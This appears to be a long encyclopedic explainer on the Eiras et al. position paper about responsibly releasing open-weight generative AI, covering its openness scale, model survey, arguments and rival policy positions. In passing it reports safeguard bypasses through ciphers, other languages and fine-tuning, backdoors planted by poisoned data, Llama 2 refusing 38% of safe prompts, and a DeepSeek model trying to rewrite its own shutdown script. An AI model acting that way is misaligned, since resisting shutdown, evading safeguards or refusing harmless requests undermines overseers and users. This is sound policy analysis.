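# The Eiras et al. position paper on responsible open-source release of generative AI

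## The paper and its measure of openness

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024), by Francisco Eiras, Aleksandar Petrov and 22 coauthors, is a position paper about whether developers should publish their generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The authors argue that developers should be allowed and encouraged, but not required, to release such models openly, provided that they follow certain safety practices and that AI has not yet made a dramatic leap in capability.

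Much of the dispute concerns a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually offers access through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for models that also come with training code, data and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models don't meet that standard. Eiras and colleagues likewise use "open source" to mean the release of every part of a system, unless they say otherwise.

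Nobody can take an open release back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies remain on private machines. A company that runs a closed model can fix it for every user at once.

Release became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for discussion. In May it turned to staged release, publishing a mid-sized version and sharing the two largest with selected partners.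 It published the full model later that year as the last step. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that gaps between releases leave time to study risks and benefits as the models grow.

Four years later, in February 2023, Meta tried a middle course by offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers and government organisations. Within days the full model was leaked on the message board 4chan, and Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had intensified the argument between supporters of open and closed research. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to warn of possible spam, fraud and malware, and a press release from Josh Hawley's Senate office described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal. Meta still released the weights of LLaMA-2 under a public licence in July.

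### Origin and funding

The paper grew out of Meta's *Open Innovation AI Research Community*, which held its first workshop in London in November 2023. A working group met in New York the following March to finish the text. Meta says the programme provides feedback on its approach to open source and supports its future model development. In their acknowledgments, Eiras and colleagues thank Meta for travel grants and logistical help, and state that it had no editorial input. They add that not every author agrees with every view in the paper. Ten of the 24 authors were at the University of Oxford, and most of the others worked at universities in the Americas and Europe.

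Meta, which has a stake in open release, convened the authors and paid for their travel. The authors suggest that commercial interest leads some opponents of open release to exaggerate its risks, and Meta's support for it could raise the same suspicion of commercial motive. The openness ratings, at least, do not favour Meta. LLaMA-2, its flagship model at the time, is rated in the middle of the scale for its weights and at the bottom for nearly everything else.

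ICML gave the paper an oral presentation. The abstract's position on regulation changed between the preprint and the proceedings. In the preprint, the authors warn that regulation will probably harm open-source generative AI while the field is still young. In the proceedings, where the title is *Position: Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), they call regulation important and ask only that it not endanger the field. Someone who supported some of the rules then under discussion could agree with this later wording, whereas the preprint predicts that those rules would do harm.

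### Near, mid and long term

The terms in the title do not stand for numbers of years. Eiras and colleagues define three stages by how widely people use generative AI and by what the technology can do:

- **Near term:** people explore existing technology, and investment and adoption grow.
- **Mid term:** use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same technology. Capabilities rise along a predictable curve without improving radically. The authors expect more systems here that handle several media or act as agents.
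- **Long term:** a technical advance produces dramatically greater capabilities. It might be a new kind of architecture or a far more efficient use of data.

The ICML paper's conclusion covers only the near and mid term. The authors say in their impact statement that disruptive, unpredictable changes would call for reassessing the risks. But they give no test or threshold for "dramatically greater", so readers have to judge whether AI is still in the mid term.

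In May 2024 most of the same group published an extension, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). They conclude that the benefits of open source outweigh its risks overall, and they support open release in the long term too. Anyone citing the group in favour of publishing far more capable systems needs this longer version, since the ICML paper makes no such claim.

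### How the openness scale works

To measure openness, the authors first list the parts needed to make, test and run a language model. Training has up to three steps. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then improves it with a much smaller set of high-quality examples. Alignment fits it to a use such as chat, typically by asking people to choose between possible answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Each step has its own code and data. Evaluation adds code and data for testing general performance, and a separate set of each for testing safety. Deployment needs the weights and inference code, the program that runs the model. This makes twelve parts, six of code and six of data, counting the weights as data.

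Every part gets a separate rating from 1 to 5, with a C for code or a D for data. A part that the developer has not released gets a 1. For a released part, the rating depends on the licence, which earns one point for each "yes" to five questions:

1. May people use the part for research?
2. May they use it for any commercial purpose?
3. May they modify it as they wish, provided they give notice?
4. May they copyright what they derive from it?
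5. May they publish what they derive from it under a different licence?

The points then translate into levels as follows.

| Level | Code | Data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not released | Not released |
| 2 | Licence with 0–1 points | Paid access through an API |
| 3 | Licence with 2–3 points | Licence with 0–3 points |
| 4 | Licence with 4 points | Licence with 4 points |
| 5 | Licence with 5 points | Licence with 5 points |

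When several licences cover one part of the pipeline, the strictest one determines how open that part is. The longer version adds that a part counts as closed if the developer withholds something essential for reproducing it accurately.

LLaMA-2's licence, for example, permits research, commercial use and copyright in derived work, but it restricts modification and does not let people put derived work under another licence. That makes 3 points, so the inference code gets C3 and the weights D3. The "yes" for commercial use is generous, because the question covers *any* commercial purpose and a footnote in the longer version limits the permission to models with up to 700 million monthly active users. A strict reading would give 2 points but the same level. Meta released neither code nor data for any of the three training steps, so those six parts get C1 or D1.

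Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is at the open end of the scale. Only five of the twelve parts apply to it, because it was not fine-tuned or aligned, and all five get the top rating. OpenAI's GPT-4 is almost entirely closed. Its weights get D2, since customers can use the model through a paid API, and its training code and data get the lowest rating. Yet its general evaluation code gets C5, four levels above LLaMA-2's. A single label for the whole model would hide this difference, which is a good argument for rating the parts separately.

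The scale is cruder for weights than for code. Level 2 is reserved for API access, so every licence with 0 to 3 points is rated D3. Meta's older OPT model, whose weights people may use only for research, therefore gets the same rating as LLaMA-2, which businesses can build products on. The broad labels are less precise still. Eiras and colleagues call everything from level 2 to level 4 "semi-open", which puts the weights of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in the same class although people can download only LLaMA-2's. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people often count models available only through an API as closed. That distinction is more useful for questions about misuse, because removing a model's safeguards is much easier for someone who has the weights.

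### The survey of 40 models

Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 40 language models released between February 2019 and December 2023. They looked for models that did well on at least one of three measures: rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between competing models' answers; citations on Google Scholar; and monthly downloads from Hugging Face. They also included other models for diversity but did not mark which ones. The totals below add up their ratings for the most important parts, counting API-only weights as closed.

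| Part | Published | Closed | Unclear | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference code | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training code | 15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training data | 14 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | 1 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Alignment data | 1 | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Safety evaluation datasets | 4 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Automatic safety evaluation code | 0 | 5 | 0 | 35 |

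The authors report a balance between open and closed for the parts that people need to run a model, and a marked skew towards closure for training data and safety evaluation. The totals support the reported balance, but the five models with the highest Chatbot Arena ratings all had closed weights. GPT-4 led with 1,243 points, while LLaMA-2, the highest-rated open-weight model, had 1,077. Of the 17 models with closed weights, six were available through a paid API.

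The skew is also real, but it rests on few cases. Developers kept supervised fine-tuning data private for 13 of the 14 models that had it. The finding on safety evaluation code comes from only five models. Eight of the nine closed safety datasets belong to models whose weights were also closed, so this column is little evidence of how developers of open-weight models behave. The entry is "not applicable" for 20 of the 23 open-weight models. If that means the developers ran no such tests, which the authors do not say, then the problem with open-weight models in this period was more that most developers had no safety tests to publish than that they hid them.

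Eleven of the 40 models score 4 or 5 on every part that applies to them, which comes close to open source in the paper's own sense. They include Pythia and Google's T5. None of the eleven has any rated data for supervised fine-tuning or alignment. The survey therefore contains no fully open aligned chat model, and the paper's case for fully open release extends beyond the models it surveyed.

The ratings also do not show whether an outsider could rebuild a model. GLM-130B, Falcon and GPT-4 all get C1 for pre-training code because their developers did not release it, even though the developers of GLM-130B and Falcon described their training procedures in detail and OpenAI did not. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this and leave reproducibility to a separate investigation.

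The totals also don't measure how much people used each model. GPT-2, with about 18 million downloads in a month, and GLM-130B, with 345, each count as one model. The authors chose part of the sample for variety, so the split between 23 and 17 describes their list and is not an estimate for the whole field. A few ratings also look like mistakes. Stable LM's pre-training data is rated D4 and its weights D5, although both have the same share-alike licence. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 is rated D1 for weights, but the authors' list of models records 728 monthly downloads of it from Hugging Face. Neither rating affects the overall pattern.

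The longer version extends the survey to 45 models, up to spring 2024. Its introduction reports a notable skew towards closure in model weights, but this contradicts the section with the data, which again describes a balance. The longer version also claims that the most open models, such as Pythia and T5, perform worst. The Chatbot Arena scores in its own table do not quite support this, because LLaMA and Stable LM scored lower than either, although their developers had withheld the pre-training code. The comparison also does not account for a model's size or age, and T5 dates from 2019. Eiras and colleagues put the ratings on a public website and asked readers to send in corrections and missing models.

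## The case for responsible open release

Eiras and colleagues think generative AI could repeat the success of open-source software if developers follow good practice. More than 60% of the world's websites, for example, use open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx. Eiras and colleagues compare open models with closed ones, so they do not count a danger against open release if closed models pose it just as much.

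Eiras et al. also base their case on a judgement about what AI could do in early 2024. They see the main dangers of the near and mid term as scams, harassment, sexual content, disinformation and bad advice to vulnerable people. They treat catastrophes such as chemical warfare as long-term risks because they consider the models of the time too limited to be a substantial concern. Someone who thinks models are no longer so limited could accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

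### The benefits

The case for open release is clearest in research. Someone who uses a closed model through an API mostly sees only its answers. The provider may hide the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may change the model between experiments. A researcher who has the weights can study the model's inner workings, alter them and let others repeat the experiment. Eiras and colleagues credit open models with helping researchers to develop direct preference optimisation, a way to train a model towards the answers people prefer that takes less computation. Open release also helps safety researchers, who have shown through open work that fine-tuning can both strengthen and remove a model's safeguards, and who can search open datasets for toxic content.

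Open models give businesses more control. A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on a provider who can change or withdraw it without warning. With the weights, the company can keep the version it tested, adapt it and run it on its own machines, so private data can stay within the company. The authors expect this control to matter especially for agents, which take actions as well as produce text. They don't promise savings, since a company using free weights still has to pay for staff, computing and security.

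Governments can also cut off access to a closed model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US export controls that temporarily restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Nobody could have restricted access to weights already on users' computers. But this independence lasts only while users have enough hardware to run the model, and their copy gradually falls behind newer models.

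Open weights can also help speakers of neglected languages. Closed models often cost too much for organisations in poorer countries and handle local languages badly. A community with the weights can train the model further on its own texts, as the developers of Bulgaria's BgGPT did with Google's Gemma 2, and others can build on the result. In the longer version of their paper, Eiras and colleagues caution that researchers still need to find out how far fine-tuning can correct a model's underlying biases.

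The last major benefit is public scrutiny. Eiras et al. cite a survey in which 61% of respondents were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it. They call open source the best way to create transparency, because anyone can examine a model and its data without asking permission. They admit that most citizens cannot follow technical research, so experts would also have to explain their findings plainly.

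The comparison with software is weaker here. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the published version. Zingg and colleagues explain that no practical equivalent exists for large language models. Retraining is very expensive, and two runs on the same data usually produce different weights, so users have to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published weights. The data is also too vast to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Outsiders can still learn a good deal, for instance by looking for test questions in the training data or probing the weights.

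### What open releases leave out

Eiras and colleagues have full release in mind here, but many developers publish much less. How much this matters depends on the benefit:

| Benefit | What people can do with weights and a permissive licence | What also requires data, training code or safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study the model's inner workings and fine-tune it | Trace memorised text or bias to its source; repeat the training |
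| Control | Run, keep and adapt the model | Find out what went into it |
| Neglected languages | Train the model further on local texts | See how well the original data covered a language |
| Public scrutiny | Test how the model behaves | Check the training data and the developer's safety claims |

In the paper's survey, most open-weight models came with their pre-training data, but developers rarely published data from later stages of training or from safety tests. LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, two of the three open-weight models that users rated highest, came without any training data.

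In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues classed Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 as models with open weights but closed data and training pipelines. They also listed 13 examples of fully transparent models, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, although three of the 13 lack some of their data. Full openness is therefore feasible, but most of the best-known open-weight models do not allow the scrutiny that Eiras et al. describe.

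### The two conceded costs

Eiras and colleagues concede that people can fine-tune an open model until it produces unsafe content. They mention GPT4Chan and the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose makers designed them to follow any instruction. They also concede that a developer cannot recall a release or force users to update it. A stricter licence might restrain researchers and law-abiding companies, if they notice the change, but malicious users will ignore it. To address these risks, Eiras and colleagues propose that developers and hosting sites adopt responsible release policies.

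Eiras et al. add in the longer version of the paper that attackers may lose interest in old models as better closed models with stricter monitoring appear. This is doubtful, because stricter monitoring gives an attacker a reason to prefer the older model, and a model that can write a convincing scam today will still be able to do so in five years.

Both harms fall partly on people who had no say. Zingg and colleagues point out that a flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a fix, and the victims may never have used the model.

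### Replies to four arguments against open release

Critics of open release argue that closed models have stronger safeguards. Eiras and colleagues reply that closed models are not clearly safer, and they expect any gap to narrow. They note that users have bypassed those safeguards by writing in cipher or another language, and by fine-tuning models through the providers' own services. It may even be impossible to prevent bad behaviour completely.

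This shows that closed models are imperfect, but not that the risks are equal. The authors themselves cite three studies for the finding that closed models typically have fewer safety and security problems:

- For *Position: TrustLLM*, Lichao Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Closed models were generally more trustworthy than most open ones, though a few open models came close. The TrustLLM website calls the gap a serious concern because people can download open-weight models so widely.
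- Another study tested whether models refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, as in "killing time". Bocconi University reports that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 answered nearly all of them and still refused unsafe ones.
- Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, mainly survey the tasks on which open models reportedly match or beat ChatGPT. Their work offers less support for a claim about safety.

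These comparisons mostly cover models as their developers released them, but the risk of misuse depends more on how much protection remains after someone tries to remove it. The provider of a closed model can filter the model's answers and block accounts. Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can enforce such filters on a private computer, and that attacks using the weights can outperform the best attacks that rely on prompts alone. Some attacks developed on open weights also work on other models, so open release may be part of the reason closed models are vulnerable.

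Critics also say that the developer of a closed model can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Eiras and colleagues answer that this is not always possible, because hackers may steal the model, rivals may copy it, and some customers run it on their own premises. They cite the leak of Meta's LLaMA and an early customer's leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. The leaks show how hard it is to control weights once they leave a company, but that is a weak reason to publish them. Thieves might also take a model that has never left its provider's servers, but the company can make theft harder, whereas publication guarantees that everyone can get the weights. The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggest that withdrawal can work in practice, even if users dislike it.

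The third dispute is about regulation. Critics say governments can make closed developers behave more safely. Eiras et al. reply that companies have still released closed models with poor safeguards and that criminals build and sell their own, so stricter rules might mostly burden legitimate users. This is a fair warning against relying on regulation alone, but the evidence for it is thin. To support their doubt that regulating closed models would stop malicious actors, they cite a 2015 news article about a mafia schism and another about Nigerian scammers. For the burden on legitimate users, they cite a paper on detecting machine-written text. One of the closed models they criticize is Elon Musk's Grok, which comes from a lawful company that regulation could reach. Criminals are harder to reach, but Eiras et al. themselves put the cost of pre-training a model in the millions, and open weights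 spare criminals that expense.

Finally, Eiras and colleagues reject the idea that the model provider must solve every safety problem. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs chemicals and equipment. A criminal may find the same information through a web search, or may ignore the model's advice. Internet providers, social media companies and the police also protect people. This reply is the strongest of the four because it addresses marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. But it shows only that the provider shares responsibility with others. The need for materials does little to limit scams, harassment or fake sexual images, which Eiras and colleagues consider among the most pressing harms. When someone runs a model at home, neither the developer nor a cloud company sees what it produces.

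In the longer version, the authors describe the extra risk from open models as marginal. They base this largely on their own qualitative ratings of existing defences, and did not measure how much more harm people could do with an open model than with a closed one.

### The five recommendations

The word "responsible" in the authors' position refers to five recommendations for developers:

| Recommendation | What a developer would do |
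|---|---|
| Data transparency | Publish training and evaluation data, including its copyright status, and keep a log of its origin and every later change |
| Open evaluation | Test the model for a range of risks before release, and help build public tests for safety and for particular fields |
| Multilevel security audits | For critical uses such as mental health, combine automated tests with expert attempts to break the safeguards, report on them publicly, and let outsiders test the model in a controlled setting |
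| Comparison with closed models | Measure the model against its closest commercial rival to see what users gain and lose by choosing it |
| Studies of societal impact | Examine how the company designs and manages its models, work on more diverse data, and report on environmental effects |

None of these sets a level of risk at which a developer should withhold the weights. A developer could follow all five, discover that the model gives useful help with serious crimes, publish that finding and release the model anyway. Eiras and colleagues also don't ask developers to test a copy whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. Zingg and colleagues argue that developers must assume before release that attackers will tamper with the model, because a released model can't be taken back.

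A good safety argument supports the advice on data. Eiras and colleagues hope that more open data will help developers make models safe from pre-training onwards instead of correcting them later. Zingg and colleagues note that filtering harmful material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public. Eiras and colleagues also expect publishing data to ease copyright disputes. Zingg and colleagues instead expect it to expose developers to more legal risk, since anyone can then search the data for copyrighted or personal material. They report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish.

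Eiras et al. want open release to remain voluntary. They fear that forcing companies to publish their models would put investment at risk, and they encourage release only where it makes economic sense. They also propose no penalty for developers who release a model without following the paper's recommendations, so in practice the safety conditions on their support for open release depend on developers' goodwill.

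### How the longer version goes further

In the longer version, Eiras and colleagues propose a policy under which governments would regulate the improper use of generative AI but not restrict open development. Developers would not be liable for other people's misuse unless their models encourage it or they had reason to know or suspect that their model or training data was illegal. Eiras and colleagues would keep good practice voluntary because they fear that regulation could suppress a fragile open-source community.

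Eiras et al. also revise the list of good practices. Before starting work, developers should consult the people a model might affect and consider whether to build it at all. Later, they should document its intended uses and consider a licence that forbids certain other uses. As an exception to open release, the paper recommends that researchers who create specialised biological tools limit access where possible, but it sets no comparable limit for general-purpose models.

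The liability rule would protect small teams that cannot foresee what strangers will do with their work. It would also remove a financial reason for caution and might leave victims of anonymous misuse with nobody to sue. Eiras and colleagues accept that some harm cannot be prevented and call for society to support those affected, but do not say who should pay.

The longer version's most far-reaching argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They call the whole discussion highly speculative. Their argument depends on technical alignment, their term for an AI system behaving as its creators and providers intend.

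Eiras et al. think that if someone builds AGI before achieving technical alignment, nobody could contain it, whether it is open or closed. They argue that open development makes unaligned AGI less likely, because more researchers can work on alignment and notice warning signs early. Open systems could also help the public watch for misuse of closed ones.

If technical alignment is achieved in time, Eiras et al. worry about who would control AGI. A closed AGI would serve the company or government that owned it, and other institutions might no longer be able to hold the owner to account. They cite allegations that tobacco, drug and social media companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. Regulators could use open AGI to check on corporations, and consumers could use it to protect themselves. They hope it might eventually help societies resolve conflicts and cooperate on problems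 such as climate change.

The main objection is that giving everyone the same system keeps people safe only if defence can keep up with attack. If an AGI could help one person cause mass deaths, other people's copies might not be able to prevent it. Technical alignment would not solve this problem, because it makes a system obey its creators and providers, and anyone with the weights can become a provider. The harm could fall on people who never used the system, and no one could recall the released weights.

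The argument about alignment research does not justify this last step either, because the extra researchers and early warnings would come mostly from open models released on the way to AGI. Those benefits are a reason to publish the earlier models, but not a later system that has become dangerous.

Open weights would not spread power evenly. Zingg and colleagues note that a country needs chips, data centres, energy and expertise to run large models, and that getting a model is often the easiest part. The companies and governments with the most hardware could therefore still benefit most from an open AGI.

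A closed AGI could still be unsafe, and the danger of concentrated power is serious. But Eiras and colleagues dismiss outside oversight of a closed AGI as very difficult and consider only release to everyone as an alternative.

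## Other positions on releasing model weights

Eiras et al. mostly compare publishing a model with keeping it closed. Other researchers have proposed arrangements in between, or have asked for evidence that Eiras et al. did not gather. Few of them want to close every model, but they disagree with the paper about which models should be exceptions to open release and what a developer has to show before publishing a model.

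### Withholding the most capable models

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open-sourcing has usually done more good than harm, both for software and for AI. But they expect that some highly capable foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) could pose risks in the near future extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and they argue that developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially". They define open-sourcing as publishing a model's architecture and weights, so their argument applies to open-weight models even if the developer keeps the data private.

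Seger and colleagues name three advantages of open release: outsiders can oversee a model, progress speeds up, and control over AI becomes less centralised. They then look for other ways to get these advantages. Two of the main options are staged release and structured access.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and checks for problems between them. It might start with its own staff, move on to selected testers, open an API to the public, and publish the weights last or not at all. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead published the weights of larger and larger versions of the model. At each step the developer can look for misuse and for abilities that its own tests missed, and it can still stop. It can no longer do so once the final weights are out, so the method depends on the checks before that step. A rival that publishes a similar model in the meantime can also make the delay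 pointless.

With structured access, the developer keeps the weights and gives people different levels of access to the model. An ordinary customer sends prompts. A vetted safety researcher might also fine-tune the model or examine its internal calculations on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights. The developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. This could provide much of the outside oversight and some of the research that Eiras et al. want from open release, although the developer would decide who counts as a researcher. It does much less for independence, because a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or a country that fears losing access, would still depend on the developer.

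Seger et al. disagree with the ICML paper mainly about when the exception to open release begins. Eiras and colleagues leave catastrophic risks to the long term, but a model that became dangerous through steady scaling would arguably still belong to their mid term, where they encourage release. Seger et al. would withhold it, because their exception depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of how suddenly it acquired them. They conflict more directly with the longer version of the Eiras paper, which supports open release even for AGI.

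### Measuring the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), another position paper at ICML 2024, asks how to tell whether open release is too risky. It calls a model open if its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer publishes. Its 25 authors include people from universities, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

They identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones and produce both their benefits and their risks. More people can get open models, users can customise them more deeply, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without sending data to the developer. The developer also cannot take them back or, by default, see how people use them.

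To find the marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step assessment based on threat modelling, a method from computer security. One of their own examples is the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, make sexual images of public figures or people they know.
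2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People have long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping tools. One Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Perpetrators also use such images for extortion.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The software runs on ordinary devices and has spread too widely to control. Social media platforms can still remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
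4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the result, people without technical skill can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce restrictions, whereas users can easily get around those on open models. Several real incidents had already caused harm.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Some of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Authorities and platforms can act against models tailored for this abuse and against the images themselves. Laws may help less where people share images anonymously or through encrypted messages.
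6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing the ones already released, and moderation on large platforms may push abuse to smaller ones.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences are hard to find. However, they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and attackers already had automated tools. The provider of a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's. The low rating holds only if defenders keep better access to the best tools and more capable models do not give attackers the advantage, so it needs checking again as models improve.

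The paper also applies the six steps to seven earlier studies, which cover scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and sexual images, including images of children. Six of the seven left the assessment incomplete. A study might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not whether the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger to society.

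This conclusion is more cautious than that of Eiras and colleagues. Both groups think marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the longer version of the Eiras paper calls that risk small. For most kinds of misuse, there was too little research to either establish or rule out a large marginal risk. The clearest evidence, on intimate images, counted against open release.

The method can understate risk, depending on the point of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including existing technology and closed models. If the comparison includes open models that are already available, each new release may add only a little risk, even when a long series of releases adds a lot. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their assessment is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought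 of.

### Setting conditions by capability

While the evidence is incomplete, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would place the burden of proof on the developer of an advanced model. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they propose tiers of release in which a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. They argue that a developer should publish the weights only with credible evidence that it can effectively reduce the risks.

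Özcan and colleagues aim their proposal at advanced general-purpose models. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them makes little sense. Under their plan, AI safety institutes and other specialists would help define thresholds, and governments would turn safety standards into policy. Özcan and colleagues worry that one company can now judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Even a company with a safety framework may not show that it has followed the framework. Meta, for example, released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own.

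Eiras and colleagues also want testing before release, but they encourage openness and leave the tests to the developer. Özcan and colleagues make openness conditional on the test results. They argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety, since developers may discover that a model is dangerous only after publishing it. The drawback of their approach is that it is hard to show that a model is safe when anyone can freely alter it. If evaluators demand too much evidence, useful models could stay closed indefinitely.

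The Chinese company DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, adopted a similar idea in a 12-page policy summary on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that permission to offer a model through the company's website or API will no longer imply permission to publish its weights, which will need separate approval. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek rates each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. One dangerous skill can therefore subject a model to the strictest conditions even if its overall scores are average.

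| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

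Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews cites a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing without filters is still milder than fine-tuning away the refusals a model learned in training, as a determined attacker would.

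DeepSeek's reasons for openness are close to those of Eiras and colleagues: research, innovation, outside scrutiny and independence from a single provider. DeepSeek's policy is also voluntary, as Eiras and colleagues would prefer. Unlike their five recommendations, though, it sets a point at which the developer must keep the weights private.

It is unclear how firm that point is. The boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. This follows from the logic of marginal risk, since an attacker would choose the stronger model anyway, but it lets the least careful developer lower the bar for everyone else. The red lines are meant to set a fixed limit from L2 upwards, but according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven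 members from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but did not report why. Its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), relied on copies that other people had saved.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had set off a political argument in the United States. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with a public letter on 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic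 as the only leading AI lab that had declined to sign. By then the letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026).

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Nvidia, argues for openness mostly on economic grounds. Businesses and universities can build on an existing model instead of training their own, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. Competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers lowers prices and spreads the gains. Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also see concentration as a safety problem, because if only a few closed models provide advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure and a few companies control a critical technology.

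Eiras and colleagues make many of the same points as the letter, but they add safety practices. The letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them, but it does not call for any particular test before release. It favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Özcan and colleagues want proof of safety before any harm occurs.

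The economic argument also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition in some markets but not to reduce a few companies' control of computing and specialised chips. Nvidia, the most prominent of the chip companies, gains when more organisations run their own models. Closed developers would also benefit commercially from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted two days before the letter. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

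Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, responded on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address his main fears, because an authoritarian government could still build a powerful model for its army or secret police without publishing it. He added that such a ban would be unlikely to stop terrorists and criminals, since it would restrain only law-abiding American companies.

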